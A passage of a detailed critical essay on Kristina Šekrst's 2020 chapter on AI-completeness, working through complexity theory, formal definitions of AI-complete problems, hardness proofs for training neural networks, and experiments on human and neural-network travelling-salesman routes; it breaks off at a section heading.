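# Kristina Šekrst's "AI-Completeness: Using Deep Learning to Eliminate the Human Factor" (2020)

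## The chapter and the complexity theory it starts from

*AI-Completeness: Using Deep Learning to Eliminate the Human Factor* (2020) is a fourteen-page book chapter by Kristina Šekrst, a Croatian philosopher and machine-learning engineer. It is about problems that researchers call AI-complete, such as understanding ordinary language, which they think are as hard as building a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can. Šekrst uses computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. She claims that building such a machine does not require an exact method for AI-complete problems, since people have no exact methods either and get by on answers that are good enough.

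PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists Šekrst as a lecturer at the University of Zagreb who specialises in logic and the philosophy of logic and has more than ten years of experience in machine-learning research and engineering. She received her doctorate in philosophy in 2022, after writing the chapter. Introducing her later book on machine consciousness, *The Illusion Engine*, Šekrst (2026) described herself as having "a foot in both philosophy and software engineering". The chapter reflects both backgrounds, with footnotes that explain classification to philosophers and qualia to engineers.

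Springer published the chapter in January 2020 in *Guide to Deep Learning Basics: Logical, Historical and Philosophical Perspectives*, edited by Sandro Skansi. Skansi is also at Zagreb, where he teaches logic, and he says on PhilPeople that he has built AI systems for banks, telecoms and government agencies. The book's twelve short chapters range from the history of mathematical logic to a lost Croatian translation program. Šekrst's is chapter 11, on pages 117–130, between one on the AI singularity and one on transhumanism. The Croatian research bibliography lists her chapter as internationally reviewed.

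### The argument and its route

The chapter has seven sections. The first introduces complexity theory using multiplication. The second covers AI-completeness and two attempts to define it formally, and the third covers philosophical doubts about whether a machine that solves AI-complete problems would understand anything. In the fourth, Šekrst cites experiments showing that people are rather good at a problem for which computer scientists have no fast exact method. The fifth and sixth discuss what neural networks had achieved in vision and language by 2019, and why training them is itself a hard problem in the technical sense. The last section returns to consciousness, on which she thinks there had been no progress.

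If people handle hard problems with approximate answers, and neural networks do too, then it is odd to demand exactness from a machine before crediting it with intelligence. Šekrst asks why we should require AI to do better than we can while treating human abilities as the summit of intelligence. Her thesis is only that "strong AI" is *possibly* within reach this way. She uses "strong AI" in two senses. In the abstract and the second section, it means artificial general intelligence, which is a matter of what a machine can do. In the third, it is the philosopher John Searle's term for a machine that really has a mind. Evidence about good-enough answers bears on the first sense, so the thesis is worth testing in that sense.

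"Human factor" is an even looser phrase, which Šekrst never defines. It appears in the title, in the heading of the last section and in one sentence, where she says that programs that crack CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter tests on websites, show that an AI-hard problem can be solved without it. It presumably means the human contribution to solving a problem, which could come from the person who types the answer, the people who label the training data or the engineer who designs the network. The title's claim is much stronger on some of these readings than on others.

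### Multiplication, and why small savings matter

Šekrst opens with multiplication because most people know one method for it and assume there is no other. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ small multiplications. Computer scientists write this as $O(n^2)$, meaning that the work grows no faster than $n^2$, up to a constant factor. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could improve on that rate. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, heard the conjecture at a seminar and within a week found a method that improved on that rate.

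Her worked example is 58 × 63, with the numbers split into 5 × 10 + 8 and 6 × 10 + 3. The school method needs four products: 5 × 6 = 30, 5 × 3 = 15, 8 × 6 = 48 and 8 × 3 = 24. Only the sum of the middle two, 63, is needed, and Karatsuba saw that one multiplication is enough to get it. Multiplying (5 + 8) by (6 + 3) gives 117, and subtracting the 30 and 24 already calculated leaves 63. The answer is 30 × 100 + 63 × 10 + 24 = 3,654.

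That is three multiplications where the school method uses four. Šekrst writes that the trick saves two, but it removes two and adds one, so it saves one. For long numbers, the method repeatedly halves the numbers and saves a quarter of the multiplications at every level. Two 1,024-digit numbers can be halved ten times, so the school method needs $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, single-digit multiplications, and Karatsuba's needs roughly $3^{10}$, or 59,049. In general, the work in Karatsuba's method grows as about $n^{1.585}$, where $n$ is the number of digits.

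Both of these are polynomial running times, which grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Her second example shows how much faster exponential growth is. A program that needs $2^n$ hours runs for 1,024 hours, about 43 days, at n = 10. It runs for 85 days at n = 11 and about 120 years at n = 20. A program that needs $n^2$ hours would go from 100 hours at n = 10 to 400 hours, less than 17 days, at n = 20.

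### The travelling salesman, P and NP

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer. The relevant example here is the travelling-salesman problem, in which a salesman has a list of cities and the distances between them, and must visit every city and return home. Finding the shortest tour is an optimisation problem. The decision version asks whether any tour is shorter than a given length L. Listing every tour is infeasible beyond small cases, because there are 181,440 tours for ten cities and about 60 million billion for twenty.

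The class P contains the decision problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP has a weaker requirement, that every yes answer have a proof a computer can check in polynomial time. The decision version of the travelling-salesman problem is to determine whether a tour shorter than L exists. It is in NP because such a tour is itself the proof, and checking it means adding up n distances. Šekrst states this version correctly in her first section, but a later footnote describes it as testing whether a given route is the shortest one. That is a different problem, because the answer depends on all the other routes, and nobody knows a quick way to check it in general.

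Reductions link hard problems to one another. A reduction is a fast procedure for rewriting any instance of one problem as an instance of another. Suppose a traveller has a map of n towns and wants to know whether some round trip visits each town exactly once using only existing roads. This becomes a travelling-salesman problem if we set the distance between two towns at 1 if a road joins them and 2 if none does, then ask whether there is a tour shorter than n + 1. A tour has n legs, so it can be that short only if every leg has length 1 and is therefore a road. A fast method for the travelling-salesman problem would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly. The reduction shows that the travelling-salesman problem is at least as hard as the round-trip problem, not the other way round.

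A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any one NP-complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Šekrst's list of NP-complete problems includes the travelling salesman, packing a knapsack, colouring a graph and satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as these but need not be in NP. Finding the shortest tour for the travelling salesman is NP-hard. The halting problem, deciding whether a given program will ever stop, is also NP-hard, and no algorithm can solve it for all programs.

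### The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Šekrst writes that NP-complete problems usually require exponential time. That was the common belief in 2020, but nobody had proved it, and a proof would have settled P versus NP. Researchers relied instead on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition has three terms, such as "x or y or not z". There are $2^n$ settings to try. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed c above zero, so even an algorithm much faster than trying every setting would still take exponential time.

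The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof by late November.

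The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. That is faster than exponential, but it is a long way from polynomial. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives OpenAI's running time as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. The improvement over $2^n$ lies in the fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, and it shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O and taking logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables, which is no improvement at all, and falls to one half only at $2^{256}$ variables.

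The real constants make matters worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's main algorithm tries every setting on any formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods on general 3-SAT only beyond about $2^{8.6\cdot 10^9}$ variables. Šekrst gives a milder example in a footnote, a 2019 multiplication method whose running time grows only as $n \log n$ but which beats its rivals only on numbers with more than $2^{4096}$ digits.

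The result also does not carry over to the travelling salesman problem, even though that problem reduces to 3-SAT, because the reduction creates too many variables. One natural encoding has a true-or-false variable for every statement of the form "city i is stop number j", so n cities become $n^2$ variables, and a modest gain in the exponent is useless once the exponent has been squared. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that the best algorithms for the problem still take roughly $2^n$ steps. A tighter encoding need not help either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for network problems whose solution must be connected, where a natural encoding needs on the order of $n \log n$ variables, which is already too many.

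Many of the older hardness results survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, derive them from a 1990 conjecture that, in effect, no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent to $n^{0.99}$, or to $n$ raised to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture. P versus NP also remains open, as Fortnow noted a week later in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He added that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method for satisfiability.

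One sentence of the chapter is now out of date, but this hardly affects Šekrst's argument. It depends only on the premise, still true today, that nobody has a fast exact method for every instance of an NP-complete problem.

### Good-enough answers and neural networks

The words "every instance" matter in that premise because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and the cases people care about are often easier. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow remarks that good tools can now often solve, or closely approximate, practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, so a proof of NP-completeness is a reason to try other approaches and no longer a reason to give up. This supports Šekrst, though it also blurs her contrast between exact and satisfactory solutions, since some of those practical answers are exact. There is still no guarantee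 that the method will be fast on the next input.

The lesson is also difficult to apply to AI. A tour has a length, so "nearly as good as the best" can mean, for example, five per cent longer than the shortest tour. It is much less clear what it would mean to understand a paragraph to within five per cent, and Šekrst does not offer a measure. She relies on how well neural networks perform on particular tasks.

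A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function to the next units. Training uses examples to adjust the weights and reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that would lower the loss.

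The procedure can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights helps although better weights exist elsewhere. Similarly, someone who improves a salesman's tour by swapping two roads at a time can reach a tour that no single swap will shorten, even though a shorter one exists. Šekrst says that local minima are often good enough, and she compares them directly with the tours that people find.

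## Formal definitions of AI-completeness and proofs that training is hard

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", but it had no comparable formal definition for at least its first fifteen years. Šekrst credits it to the Mexican computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, citing a foreign policy paper that John Mallery presented to the International Studies Association in 1988. By 1991 the term was in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), quotes the entry, according to which solving an AI-complete problem presupposes building a human-level intelligence and is, "in other words, just too hard".

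A year later, in his *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Shapiro made the idea more specific. He argued that a full solution in any one of the field's core areas would amount to a generally intelligent program. Šekrst lists these areas as natural language, problem-solving and search, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision, and robotics. Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. This doesn't follow, since a system could contain a great deal of knowledge and still be unable to plan a journey. His argument for vision depends on a broad definition of "interpreting" an image. A program could caption a photograph of a dinner party without identifying why one guest looks embarrassed, unless we define captioning to include that.

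### Hardness by agreement

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA* (2003), needed something more exact because they wanted to build website security on it. They define an AI problem by three things, written $(S, D, f)$: the collection $S$ of cases to solve, the probability $D$ with which each case comes up, and the function $f$ that gives each case its right answer. For a distorted-word test, $S$ contains the distorted pictures, $D$ describes how often the website produces each one, and $f$ maps a picture to its word. (Šekrst describes $f$ as deciding whether an instance belongs to a set. That is too narrow, because its output can be any string of bits.)

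Some fraction of people must answer correctly with probability above a threshold δ. They may take as long as they like, even hundreds of years. The problem is hard if no current program reaches a success rate of δ within a running time τ and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

Von Ahn and colleagues regard the human brain as a program, so they think nobody could ever prove that no program passes a test that people pass. They therefore rely on agreement, as cryptographers do when they assume that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. They also warn that the definition "should not be inspected with a philosophical eye", since they do not mean it to cover everything in AI.

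Šekrst thinks the definition should be inspected philosophically, and that philosophers had been doing this for a long time. She also objects to measuring a problem's difficulty by the percentage of researchers who agree that it is hard. She is right that agreement could not establish AI-completeness. Under this definition, a problem stops being hard once somebody writes a program that solves it, and solving one hard problem need not help with another, so a program that reads distorted words may be no help with translation. But von Ahn and colleagues were not trying to define AI-completeness. Šekrst prefers Shapiro's list, which rests on the judgement of one expert instead of many.

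### The Human Oracle and the Turing test

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, does connect the problems. He imagines a Human Oracle, a device that can compute anything that at least one human mind can compute. An AI problem is one the Human Oracle can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every other AI problem reduces to it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not the Oracle can solve it. His example of an AI-hard problem is programming from a description in ordinary language, because the description could be "Write a program to pass Turing test", and he did not know whether any human could do that.

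Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so that a judge cannot tell it from a person. The Human Oracle can solve it by definition, since the test requires human-level performance and the Oracle produces it. To reduce any AI problem to the Turing test, he gives the problem's input string to the test-taker as a question and treats the output string as the expected answer. Copying the question is fast, so the reduction takes polynomial time.

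He then argues that question answering and speech understanding are AI-complete too. A machine that answers questions as well as people do could supply the replies in a Turing test, provided it can use information from earlier questions. A machine that understands speech could answer written questions if text-to-speech software read them aloud.

A reduction can be this easy and still be valid. Complexity theory also has a problem that is NP-complete almost by definition, which is to decide, given a checking program, an input and a time limit, whether the program would accept some proof for that input within the limit. The theory became interesting when Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 problems, including packing a knapsack, were NP-complete, although many of them look nothing like one another. Yampolskiy names Karp's work as his model, but his own reductions are all between conversational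 tasks. Question answering is already most of a Turing test, and speech understanding is question answering done aloud. He has not shown that any narrow, independently described task is as hard as all the rest.

A machine could also pass the test without solving the problem. In Alan Turing's 1950 sample dialogue, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, then takes thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong. Both are good answers in an imitation game. A machine that passes Turing tests might likewise give a believable refusal when asked to solve a hard mathematical problem. Yampolskiy avoids this by fixing the expected answer in advance, but the test then requires a machine to answer correctly whatever any human could answer. That is very close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, so it is unsurprising that everything reduces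 to it.

The analogy with NP is also weak because solutions to NP problems are quick to check, while solutions to AI-complete problems may not be. Yampolskiy lists judging a Turing test among the problems that researchers suspect are AI-complete. If they are right, judging the test is as hard as passing it.

### Chess and the meaning of "polynomial"

Yampolskiy excludes chess because a starting position on a standard board can encode only limited information, so most Turing-test questions could not be turned into chess problems. A rough count supports his claim. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so an arrangement of pieces carries at most $64 \log_2 13$, or about 237 bits, which is less than thirty characters of plain text.

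Unfortunately, human conversation is also finite. People can read only so much in a lifetime, so a Human Oracle made of actual human minds faces a finite number of possible questions. Polynomial time describes how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit. If there are only finitely many inputs, a program can in principle store every answer in a table and look any of them up within some fixed time. The table would be absurdly large, since there are about $10^{143}$ possible 100-character messages using only the 26 letters and the space. But the theory ignores constants, however large, so by its standards every AI problem is already easy.

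Yampolskiy allows Turing reductions, in which a program that solves one problem may consult a solver for another. A program with the table could look up the answer to any AI problem without consulting the chess solver. Read literally, the definition therefore makes chess AI-complete instead of excluding it.

Complexity theorists avoid this problem in chess by letting the board grow. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an $n \times n$ board takes exponential time. The equivalent for human abilities would be an idealised person with unlimited memory and lifespan, and somebody would have to specify what such a person can do. Von Ahn and colleagues saw the difficulty and wrote that their AI problems "do not deal with asymptotics", so their τ is an actual running time. Šekrst criticises their definition, but on this point it is more careful than the one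 she relies on.

### Splitting the work between person and machine

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, include the person in the model of computation. A computer can put questions to a human being, and the cost of an algorithm is a pair

$$\langle \phi_H, \phi_M \rangle,$$

where $\phi_H$ is the human's share of the work and $\phi_M$ is the machine's. Šekrst's first example is turning an image of text into characters, with a likely cost of $\langle O(1), \mathrm{poly}(n)\rangle$. The human share stays the same however long the document is, presumably because a person could identify each letter shape once and leave the rest to the computer.

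Her other example is a Turing test in which the machine gets its replies from a person. Suppose the conversation has ten sentences. If the person remembers what came before, the machine sends each sentence once, for a total of 10. If the person remembers nothing, the machine must resend the whole conversation every time, which comes to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 sentences. For twenty sentences the totals are 20 and 210. For $n$ sentences, the machine sends a person without memory $n(n+1)/2$ sentences, which grows as $n^2$. The machine's complexity is therefore $O(n^2)$. The human's complexity is $O(n)$ if we count only the questions put to the person, or $O(n^2)$ if we also count reading time.

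These pairs measure how much passes between the person and the machine. The person does all the thinking in each version, and the pairs would be the same for small talk as for an oral examination in physics, so they are a poor guide to how hard the task would be for a machine alone. Šekrst could, however, have used them to define the "human factor" as $\phi_H$. Eliminating it would then mean reducing $\phi_H$ to zero while keeping $\phi_M$ manageable. She does not make this connection.

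### What is hard about training

None of these definitions comes with a proof that any AI task takes a long time. Šekrst finds such proofs in work on training neural networks. In the late 1980s Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network has any choice of weights that makes it right on every example in a given training set. He also proved that the problem remains NP-complete if the network only has to be right on two-thirds of the examples.

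Judd's hard cases used irregular networks that grew with the number of inputs, so small, regular networks might still have been easy to train. Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that training is hard even for a very small network. (Šekrst says this came five years after Judd's 1988 paper, but they presented it in 1988 and published the journal version in 1992.) Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, feeding two hidden units, which feed one output unit. Each of these three units outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold.

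Blum and Rivest reduce a problem called set splitting to training this network. Suppose there are three people and two committees, one made up of persons 1 and 2 and the other of persons 2 and 3. The problem is to decide whether we can divide the people into two teams so that neither committee is entirely on one team. Blum and Rivest turn each person into a negative training example (100, 010 or 001) and each committee into a positive one with a 1 for each member (110 and 011). They also make 000 a positive example.

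Each hidden unit has to separate the negative examples of one team from all the positive ones. Here person 2 can be one team and persons 1 and 3 the other. One unit computes $-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3$, which is −1 for 100 and 001 and at least 0 for every other example. The other computes $3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$, which is −1 only for 010. A threshold of −½ makes the required separation in both units.

This would fail if a whole committee were on one team. Any unit that gave both 100 and 010 totals below −½ would give 110 an even lower total, because the total for 110 is the sum of the other two, but 110 is supposed to be positive. Suitable weights therefore exist exactly when a suitable division into teams exists. Six more examples, using three extra inputs, rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the two hidden units.

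Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can decide for every set of examples whether this network can fit it perfectly. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that photographs or sentences produce the hard sets. Using a different network can also make training easier. Blum and Rivest describe a variant that is also NP-complete to train, and show that a single unit can classify anything the variant can if it also receives the products of all pairs of the original inputs. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds that unit's weights in polynomial time. This fits Šekrst's remark that networks larger than necessary seem easier to train.

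The type of unit also matters. Gradient descent needs outputs that change slightly when the weights change slightly, but a threshold unit's output usually stays the same. Blum and Rivest left open whether training is also hard with smooth units, though they expected it to be. Later proofs showed that it is for some smooth units under extra conditions.

Šekrst answers that local minima can be good enough, and that engineers can add machines and use faster chips. More hardware does little against exponential growth, since a thousand times as much computing power raises the largest n that a $2^n$ search can handle by only about ten. Judd's two-thirds result also weakens the "good enough" argument, because it shows that training remains hard in the worst case even if a mediocre fit is acceptable.

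Šekrst could make a better argument. In training, as in the travelling salesman problem, the cases people care about are often not the worst ones. Blum and Rivest proved that fitting the training examples perfectly is hard, but a perfect fit is not the goal, and engineers can usually do without one. A network that fits the training examples perfectly may do badly on new ones, as she explains in a footnote on overfitting.

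### Is even "slightly better than chance" too hard?

A more recent argument would rule out approximate answers too. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), published in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, claim a formal proof that building human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with human behaviour. She must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

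$$p_A(n) \ge g(n) + \epsilon(n).$$

In this formula, $n$ is the length of the situations, $p_A(n)$ is the chance that the program responds suitably to a random situation, and $g(n)$ is the success rate of blind guessing, which is the share of possible behaviours that suit the situation. The standard for "good enough" is very low. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are suitable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Ingenia may also fail on many of her attempts.

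The proof starts from a problem known to be intractable. We are given samples labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and we must decide which is true. If we had a learning method that met Ingenia's standard, we could decide by running it on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance. So, on the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient learning method can meet that standard.

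Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the informal argument uses $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof uses it for any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on the artificial samples the reduction gives it, and then the reduction would not work. The theorem is therefore that no efficient method learns every such distribution, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s.

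Guerzhoy's best example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", the mathematics of the proof stays the same and implies that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would imply that no machine can learn to tell images of above-average brightness from darker ones.

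One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes examples as hard as any. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small and people do long calculations on paper. If the training data include these written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. Without them, some cases are impossible to learn, but for reasons that reveal little about intelligence. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key.

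I think Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof. It doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable, and he doesn't claim that it does. Nobody may ever find a network design suited to it. But his reply also changes what Šekrst needs to argue. Lowering the standard doesn't get around the theorem, which already allows for very low standards. A network can succeed anyway because images and human behaviour have much structure, and some network designs suit that structure. Šekrst mentions specialised networks but bases her argument on the quality of the answers.

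### Complexity as "the only limiting factor"

In the last paragraph of the chapter, Šekrst writes that computational complexity has received too little attention in defining AI, and that "it seems to be the only limiting factor" on the way to AGI. "It" could refer to complexity or to the lack of attention, and neither reading fits the rest of the chapter well.

If Šekrst means that complexity itself is the barrier, her claim conflicts with her thesis about good-enough answers, which implies that the hardness of exact solutions is not what stands in the way. If she means that the barrier is the neglect of complexity theory, it is odd that the successes she reports in vision and language came from engineers who trained networks without first solving any of the theory's open problems.

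She could mean practical limits. She cites an object-detection method that took 2.5 days on a graphics processor to train on 5,000 images and needed hundreds of gigabytes of storage. Such limits do hold research back, but cheaper chips and better engineering ease them, and they would exist even if P equalled NP. The word "only" would still be wrong, because in the same paragraph Šekrst lists context awareness and unexpected situations among the problems that remain AI-hard, and she gives no reason to think that researchers lack only the computing time to solve them. Faster computers would not help if researchers do not know what to train a machine to do in an unexpected situation.

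## Experiments on people and neural networks

The "good enough" argument depends on evidence that people and neural networks do well on problems nobody can solve both exactly and quickly. For people, Šekrst cites two psychology studies on travelling-salesman routes. For machines, she relies mostly on four papers from 2015 to 2019, about routes, simple questions, new materials and CAPTCHAs.

### Routes drawn by hand

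In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave people patterns of dots and asked them to draw the shortest path through every dot and back to the start. In one experiment, 45 people each tried seven 10-dot problems, and in the other, 20 people each tried seven 20-dot problems. They had at most five minutes per problem. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) compares the results with those of three simple rules that a computer can follow.

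Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the route always goes to the closest unvisited dot, so it depends on the starting point. The other two rules start with a loop around the outermost dots, like a rubber band stretched around pegs, and then add the inner dots one by one. "Cheapest insertion" adds the dot that lengthens the route least, and "largest angle" adds the dot where the route would bend least. The table gives the average excess over the shortest route, excluding one standard 10-dot problem.

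| Route | 10 dots | 20 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Best person on each problem | 0% | 1.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, average over starting dots | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, best starting dot | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Cheapest insertion | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Largest angle | 4.3% | 11.0% |

Šekrst writes that people's routes were close to the best known ones or "an order of magnitude better" than well-known heuristics. The quoted phrase comes from MacGregor and Ormerod, but these figures don't support it for a typical person. The average person's route beat an average nearest-neighbour route by a factor of less than two and was longer than the cheapest-insertion route at both sizes. Only the best human routes, out of 45 or 20 attempts, come near a tenfold advantage. It is still fair to say that people do well, since they came within 6% of the shortest route after a few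 minutes with a pencil.

People seem to manage this by looking at the overall shape. In 449 of the 455 routes, they visited the outermost dots in order around the edge, and only 11 routes had lines that crossed. The shortest route on a flat map always visits the outermost dots in order and never crosses itself, so people who follow the outline avoid most of the bad routes. Problems got harder with the number of dots inside the outline, not the total number of dots.

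This matters because the travelling-salesman problem need not come with a map. In the general version, the salesman has only a table of distances, which could be ticket prices, so there is no outline to follow. Good-enough answers can then be as hard to find as exact ones. For example, the earlier problem of finding a round trip through n towns by existing roads becomes a travelling-salesman problem if the distance between two towns is 1 when a road joins them and 10n when none does. If a round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n, while any tour that uses a missing road is longer than 10n. A method that always found a tour at most ten times as long as the shortest would therefore find the round trip whenever one exists, which is an NP-complete problem. The same argument works with 10 replaced by a hundred or a million.

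The shortest tour is much easier to approximate on a flat map. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time methods can get within any fixed percentage of its length. The experiments tested people on this version of the problem, so they don't show that people are good at NP-complete problems in general.

### Larger problems and combined routes

The other study of people, *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Combinatorial Problems* (Yi, Steyvers and colleagues, 2012), analysed routes that 101 people had drawn on a computer through larger maps of 30, 60 and 90 points. The routes were on average 8.1%, 10.2% and 9.6% longer than optimal, respectively. Together with the 1996 figures, these results suggest that people get worse as problems grow from 10 points to 60 and then roughly level off, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

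People also don't slow down much as problems get larger. Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, timed people on problems of 10 to 120 points and found that the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. That is impressive, but people were producing decent routes, not the shortest ones. None of these studies used close to a thousand points. MacGregor and colleagues mention that computers had found a guaranteed shortest tour of 2,392 cities by 1986, so a machine could already beat people at every size in these experiments.

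Yi and colleagues wanted to know whether a crowd's routes could be combined into a better route than any one person's. Because the average of two routes is not a route, they counted how many people had joined each pair of points and gave each link a score that fell as more people chose it. A program then looked for the route through all the points with the lowest total score, without using the points' locations.

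The combined routes were on average 0.2% longer than the shortest possible routes, compared with 9.3% for individuals and 2.4% for the best individual. On the 90-point problem, the combined route was the shortest possible. Šekrst correctly reports that the combined solution beat most individuals.

However, the program that combined the routes was a very good travelling-salesman solver. Yi and colleagues also chose the formula for turning agreement into link weights by checking which settings worked best on these same problems, and the worst settings gave routes that were 5.6% too long on average. The solver and the tuning therefore explain some of the result. A much simpler method, which needs neither a solver nor tuned settings, was to pick the one person's route that shared the most links with everyone else's. It gave routes 2.8% too long, better than all but one of the 101 people. The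 crowd effect is therefore real, although the 0.2% figure overstates it.

Šekrst suggests that combining several machine-learning methods might come close to a human-like solution. Yi and colleagues give some reason to expect combined solutions to be better than individual ones. It is less clear why combining solutions would make them more human-like, since no individual in the study drew routes as good as the combined ones.

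### A similar route can be a long one

Her main example of a neural network applied to an NP-hard problem comes from *Data-Driven Approximations to NP-Hard Problems* (2017), by Milan, Rezatofighi and colleagues. (Her reference list gives this paper the title of Stephen Judd's 1988 paper, *Learning in Neural Networks*.) Milan and colleagues used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward from earlier steps.

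Networks usually learn routes by imitation. The training program shows the network a good route and penalises it for each wrong link. Milan and colleagues point out that this penalty may not reflect a route's length. In their example, the shortest route has length 310, and two other routes, of lengths 340 and 400, each have two wrong links, so both would get the same penalty. Even a route that closely resembles the shortest one can be long if the few links that differ are long enough.

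To address this, they compared the lengths of the two routes before each adjustment and changed the weights only if the example route was shorter than the network's own. They trained a network on 10,000 sets of 20 places from a map of Qatar. They produced the example routes by running the nearest-neighbour rule from each of the 20 places and keeping the shortest result.

On 1,000 test problems, the network's routes had an average length of 3.45, a clear improvement on the 3.80 of a network with the usual training. But nearest-neighbour routes averaged 3.43 from an average starting place, and 3.09 when the best of 20 was used. The improved network was therefore about as good as a very simple rule, and its routes were 12% longer than the best-of-20 routes, the kind it had learned from. Šekrst says the method "produces highly accurate results with minimal computational costs", and the abstract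 makes much the same claim, but this is too generous for the travelling salesman problem.

The networks did better on other tasks. One task was to match eight points on one photograph of a motorbike with the same points on another, which is NP-hard when the number of points can grow. The network got 76% of the matches right, against 66% for a standard approximate method and 70% for the best of ten runs of that method. But this was an average over only ten test samples, and the network could handle only problems of the size it was built for. NP-hardness concerns how much harder a problem gets as it grows, so we can learn little about it from a network that always matches eight points.

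Bello, Pham and colleagues' *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) would have been a better example for Šekrst. They rewarded the network directly for shorter tours instead of training it by imitation, and its tours were close to the shortest possible on maps of up to 100 points. They also found optimal solutions to knapsack problems with up to 200 items.

The difference between resembling a good answer and being one also affects Šekrst's comparison between local minima and human routes. A local minimum is "good enough" if the training loss is low, while a route is good enough if it is short. Milan and colleagues show that a network can have a low loss and still produce routes that aren't short, even though both are easy to measure. We can detect this in a route by adding up the distances. Language has no such measure, so a low loss is weaker evidence that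 an answer in language is good.

### Twenty toy tasks

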